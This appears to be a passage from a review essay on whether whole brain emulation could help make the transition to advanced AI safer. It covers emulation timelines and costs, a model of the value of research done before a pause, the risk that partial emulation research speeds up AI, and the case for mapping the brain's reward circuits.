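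Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its builders would have to combine data from many brains. Emulating a particular trustworthy person would take longer still.

AI may not bring these dates forward by much. Schons points out that emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. If such work made up half of a twenty-year project, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave ten years. Jain and Lichtman (2026) are more hopeful. They expect AI to drive much of the future progress in brain mapping and to make sophisticated circuit simulations possible. These views are compatible, since Jain and Lichtman have in mind work done on computers. Schons took up emulation hoping it would make AI safer, but he writes in the Asimov Press essay that the speed of AI development has made him less certain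 that it would.

Some people have hoped for much faster progress. In May 2023 about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to reduce the danger from AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome thought it might be possible to upload a human brain within five years, after a scan costing less than $100 million. More than three of those years have passed, and $100 million is now an optimistic price for mapping a mouse brain. The organisers recognised that the strategy would fail if AGI came very soon. Foresight Institute's *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023* (2023) summarises another talk, in which Lisa Thiergart said she had shortened her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five.

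A smaller workshop that January had compared emulation with other ways brain technology might help align AI, such as using brain recordings as a reward signal. Sixteen people spent two hours ranking six groups of approaches. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) reports that they found the most valuable approaches to be the least feasible and the slowest, and agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain. They ranked each approach's value assuming it would succeed, so a high rank for value was not a recommendation to fund it. These were a small group's quick impressions, but nothing since then has made emulation look much more feasible compared with AI.

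### Building and running an emulation with AGI's help

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether emulation would still be useful after AGI. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, gives the author's username as djbinder. The ideas are djbinder's, but the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the rough calculations behind many of the figures.

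Suppose that scientists had an AGI to help them. It could trace neurons and write software very quickly, but three physical jobs would remain.

| Job | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Find out how neurons change with experience, using cells grown in a laboratory | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse brain, then compare the result with real mice | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

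Each job mostly depends on the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The neurons alone need one to three months to mature in a dish. djbinder thinks the process could take as little as six months if simulations replaced most of the experiments and everything worked the first time, but it could easily take more than a year.

Even a year seems too short to check whether an emulation's character changes over time, which matters most for safety. An emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a person, so its builders would need a year to notice a change that took five years of its life.

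The emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mainly because its synapses take up so much memory. At $2 an hour per processor, it would cost $40,000 an hour (range $20,000 to $80,000). Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000, 40 times the $200 that djbinder assumes for a senior professional. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. One percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulated people.

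The estimate of 20,000 processors assumes that many of the brain's weakest synapses can be deleted, which nobody has tested in a detailed simulation. Keeping them would take about 40,000 processors and cost an extra $40,000 an hour. Someone who wanted a faithful copy of a trustworthy person might prefer to pay that.

If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the cost of running an emulation at human speed would fall to the professional's rate of $200 an hour in about 19 years. Other AI would also have become cheaper by then.

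Cost might not matter for a few very important jobs. Twenty emulations checking the work of a superhuman AI around the clock would cost about $7 billion a year, which governments or large companies could afford. But living experts with AI tools could do the same checking for a tiny fraction of that, though more slowly. An emulation would have to offer something that neither living people nor other AI could, and being five times faster is probably not enough.

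### What an earlier start would buy during a pause

According to djbinder, the best case for emulation is a worldwide pause on developing more powerful AI that lasts long enough for people to build and use emulations. Research done before the pause would help by making emulations ready sooner, in case the pause collapsed.

Let T be the number of months that emulation would take from the start of the pause, and Δ the number of months that earlier research would save. Suppose that the pause has the same small chance h of collapsing in each month. The earlier research changes the outcome only if the pause collapses in the gap between the two finishing dates. The chance that the pause lasts about T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within Δ months is about hΔ, so

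gain ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the pause will probably last long enough anyway. If h is large, the pause will probably collapse long before either date. To find the value in between that gives the largest gain, differentiate with respect to h, which gives Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT). This is zero when h = 1/T, so the gain is at most

Δ/(eT)

By djbinder's estimate, $100 million of research would save about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the maximum gain is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

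| Average length of the pause | h | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/3 | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 1/12 | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 1/60 | 0.4% |

A typical gain of 0.3% is then multiplied by three guesses: a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that the world could then agree on a pause, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction if the emulations arrived in time. On these figures, $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million.

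The algebra is correct, but the 0.3-month figure rests on guesses. The essay assumes that all the emulation research done before AGI would save between half a month and three months, and it credits the $100 million project with a part of that saving proportional to its share of the spending. The savings are small because djbinder thinks the slowest job, finding out how neurons change with experience, needs AI nearly as capable as AGI. A project aimed at that job might save much more time. If it saved three months, the maximum gain would rise to about 9%. It could also save nothing if it measured the wrong molecules.

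A constant h is also doubtful, because governments might agree on a pause with a fixed end date. Suppose the date is known and the emulation is equally likely to be ready at any time in the twelve months around it. Finishing 0.3 months sooner then raises the chance of being in time by 0.3/12, or 2.5 percentage points. This is more than the supposed maximum, though still small.

A three-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe is not obviously a poor return either. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the project would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each, which is close to what the best health charities achieve. By djbinder's standard, however, emulation research before AGI is probably not worth the money, except perhaps for a project of about $10 million. That standard must therefore be much more demanding than the one used for health charities, and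 the conclusion depends on there being better ways to spend money on AI safety.

The arrival of strong AI makes the estimate more pessimistic in one respect. The essay expects almost no benefit from earlier research if AGI is less than five years away, because a field this small can't hire and train people quickly. By some definitions of AGI, it is already too late for an early start.

### A second transition

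If emulations were built during a pause, people would still have to deal with more powerful AI afterwards. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that people might face only one dangerous transition if AI came first, but would face two if emulation came first, one when the emulations arrived and another when somebody, perhaps the emulations themselves, built a more capable AI.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that going straight to superhuman AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and that introducing emulations has a 5% chance. If r is the risk from the AI that comes after the emulations, the total risk with emulations first is

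1 − 0.95 × (1 − r)

This is less than 20% only if r is below about 15.8%, so the emulations would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth just to make up for the danger they added. They might do this by helping with alignment research, but 20 emulated researchers would be a small addition to the people and AI systems already working on it.

Now that strong AI exists, Bostrom's argument applies mainly if AI development is paused. Without a pause, emulation can't delay the transition to AI or come before it. During a pause, a government would still have to ask whether emulations would reduce the risk of eventually resuming AI development by more than the risk they added.

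### When research stops partway

Anyone who tried to emulate a human brain would first learn a great deal about brains, and other people might use that knowledge to build the poorly understood, brain-inspired AI that Bostrom feared most. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, two other early researchers on AI risk, also raised this possibility. Bostrom therefore thought that promoting emulation made sense only for someone with an unusual combination of views. Among other things, this person would have to be very pessimistic about aligning AI, fairly relaxed about brain-inspired AI, and convinced that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. The last of these views is now very hard to believe.

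*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a long essay on LessWrong, turns this worry into an argument against the whole field. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, because AI developers could build on whatever worked. The essay calls such results partial brain emulations. Examples might include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or a simulated mouse cortex that somebody could enlarge and train like any other AI.

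Machine learning makes partial results more dangerous, according to the essay. When researchers can't measure some part of the brain, they may train an artificial part to do its job. A part that works is much easier to find than the one people have, so each repair tends to make the system more capable without making it more human. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then drift away from human behavior as its artificial learning rules took over. The essay also argues that secrecy probably wouldn't help, because emulation would take too many people and years for a single sealed-off project.

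Whether a project is worthwhile depends partly on its chance of complete success, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a project has a 5% chance of succeeding completely, which would reduce the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, and a 45% chance of stopping at partial results that AI developers can use, which would increase the risk by 2 points. The expected benefit is 1 point and the expected harm is 0.9, so the project is barely worthwhile. If the chance of complete success is only 2.5%, the expected benefit falls to 0.5 points, which is less than the expected harm. Nobody knows the real numbers, but complete success seems much less likely than partial results.

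Figures in another appendix to djbinder's essay give an estimate of how much partial results would speed up AI. The appendix attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and assumes that $100 million would pay for about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives a speedup of about 0.2%, or less than a day for each year that remains before AGI. This is good evidence that ordinary brain research does little to speed up AI. It is weaker evidence about emulation research, because the 3% comes mostly from work that was not trying to reproduce the brain's learning algorithm. A project that did reproduce it might contribute far more than its share.

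Several readers thought that existing AI had made the problem less important. One argued that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are improving their models without help from neuroscience, and that if governments banned AI research, nobody could exploit the leak. The essay's author replied that a ban would be hard to enforce against small groups working on theory, and that emulation research would amount to AGI research under another name. The author also pointed out that the plan relies on an emulated person being able to do something important that existing AI can't. If so, partial results might give AI that ability too soon.

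The second reply works against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who want them for their character, since a trustworthy person could be useful even if AI were cleverer. The first reply is stronger and exposes a problem for djbinder's best case. Emulations would be most useful during a pause, but that is also when leaked results would do the most damage. Any pause that made an exception for emulation research would need strict rules about who could see the results.

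### Mapping the circuits behind drives

According to the essay, brain mapping might be an exception to its argument. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) had asked whether faster mapping would make the arrival of superhuman AGI more or less likely to go well. He bases his answer on dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He wants scientists to understand the steering subsystem first, because otherwise developers could build a brain-like AGI before anyone knows how to make it compassionate. He complains that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem.

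Byrnes argues that wiring maps could help correct this. A map of the cortex mainly records what one animal has learned, as a file of weights does for a language model, and gives only indirect clues about the learning algorithm. Scientists already have a huge literature on the cortex and a map of a cubic millimetre of it, so he expects more maps to add little. He expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to add more, because these regions contain many small circuits, each with its own job and wiring. In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he estimates that there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Maps could show which groups to study first, though they wouldn't replace this work.

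In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case. They note that the fragments mapped so far omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and they hope these circuits will help AI developers design better reward functions. Their support is not entirely independent of Byrnes's post, since Adam Marblestone commented on a draft of it.

A map alone would not explain compassion. Byrnes also wants data on neuropeptides and their receptors, followed by experiments. He suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A whole-brain map would also include the cortex, the part that most worries opponents of emulation. Researchers could avoid this by mapping only the deep regions, which would also be far cheaper. The human hypothalamus, for example, has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres, roughly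 a 300th of the brain's.

Byrnes agrees with the essay that an organisation trying to emulate a human brain would probably do more harm than good. He also doubts that emulation could come before brain-like AGI. Scientists have to understand a circuit to know which details they can leave out, and once they understood enough for emulation, someone could use that knowledge to write a brain-like AGI. If they had a complete human connectome by then, emulation and AGI might arrive almost together. But emulation could take years longer if, for example, the scan had missed some of the chemistry that stores memories.

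They disagree about how much risk to accept to learn about alignment. The essay's author distrusts anyone who offers to speed up AI slightly in return for a large gain in safety, because people have often made that promise and the results have been bad. Byrnes shares some of this distrust but thinks each proposal should be judged on its details. His distinction between the two subsystems gives a reasonable way to judge these proposals. AI developers can build a capable machine without knowing how the brain produces compassion, so they are unlikely to work it out themselves, and telling them would do little to make their machines more capable.

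Strong AI built by other means weakens Byrnes's case more than he expected. In 2023 he thought that language models would stop improving before they could transform the world, which would leave time to study the brain. He also thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fly brain replied that even a mouse map within a decade was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has since suggested 2040, 2050 or later for a basic human map. By then, developers may already have set the goals of far more capable machines. Those machines may also learn so differently from a brain that a reward function copied from the hypothalamus would not have the same effect in them.

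Smaller projects could produce results sooner. Researchers could map the mouse hypothalamus before anyone has a method that can handle a human brain. If the map helped neuroscientists work out what makes a mouse look after her pups, AI researchers could try a similar reward in a machine and test whether it learned to care for others.
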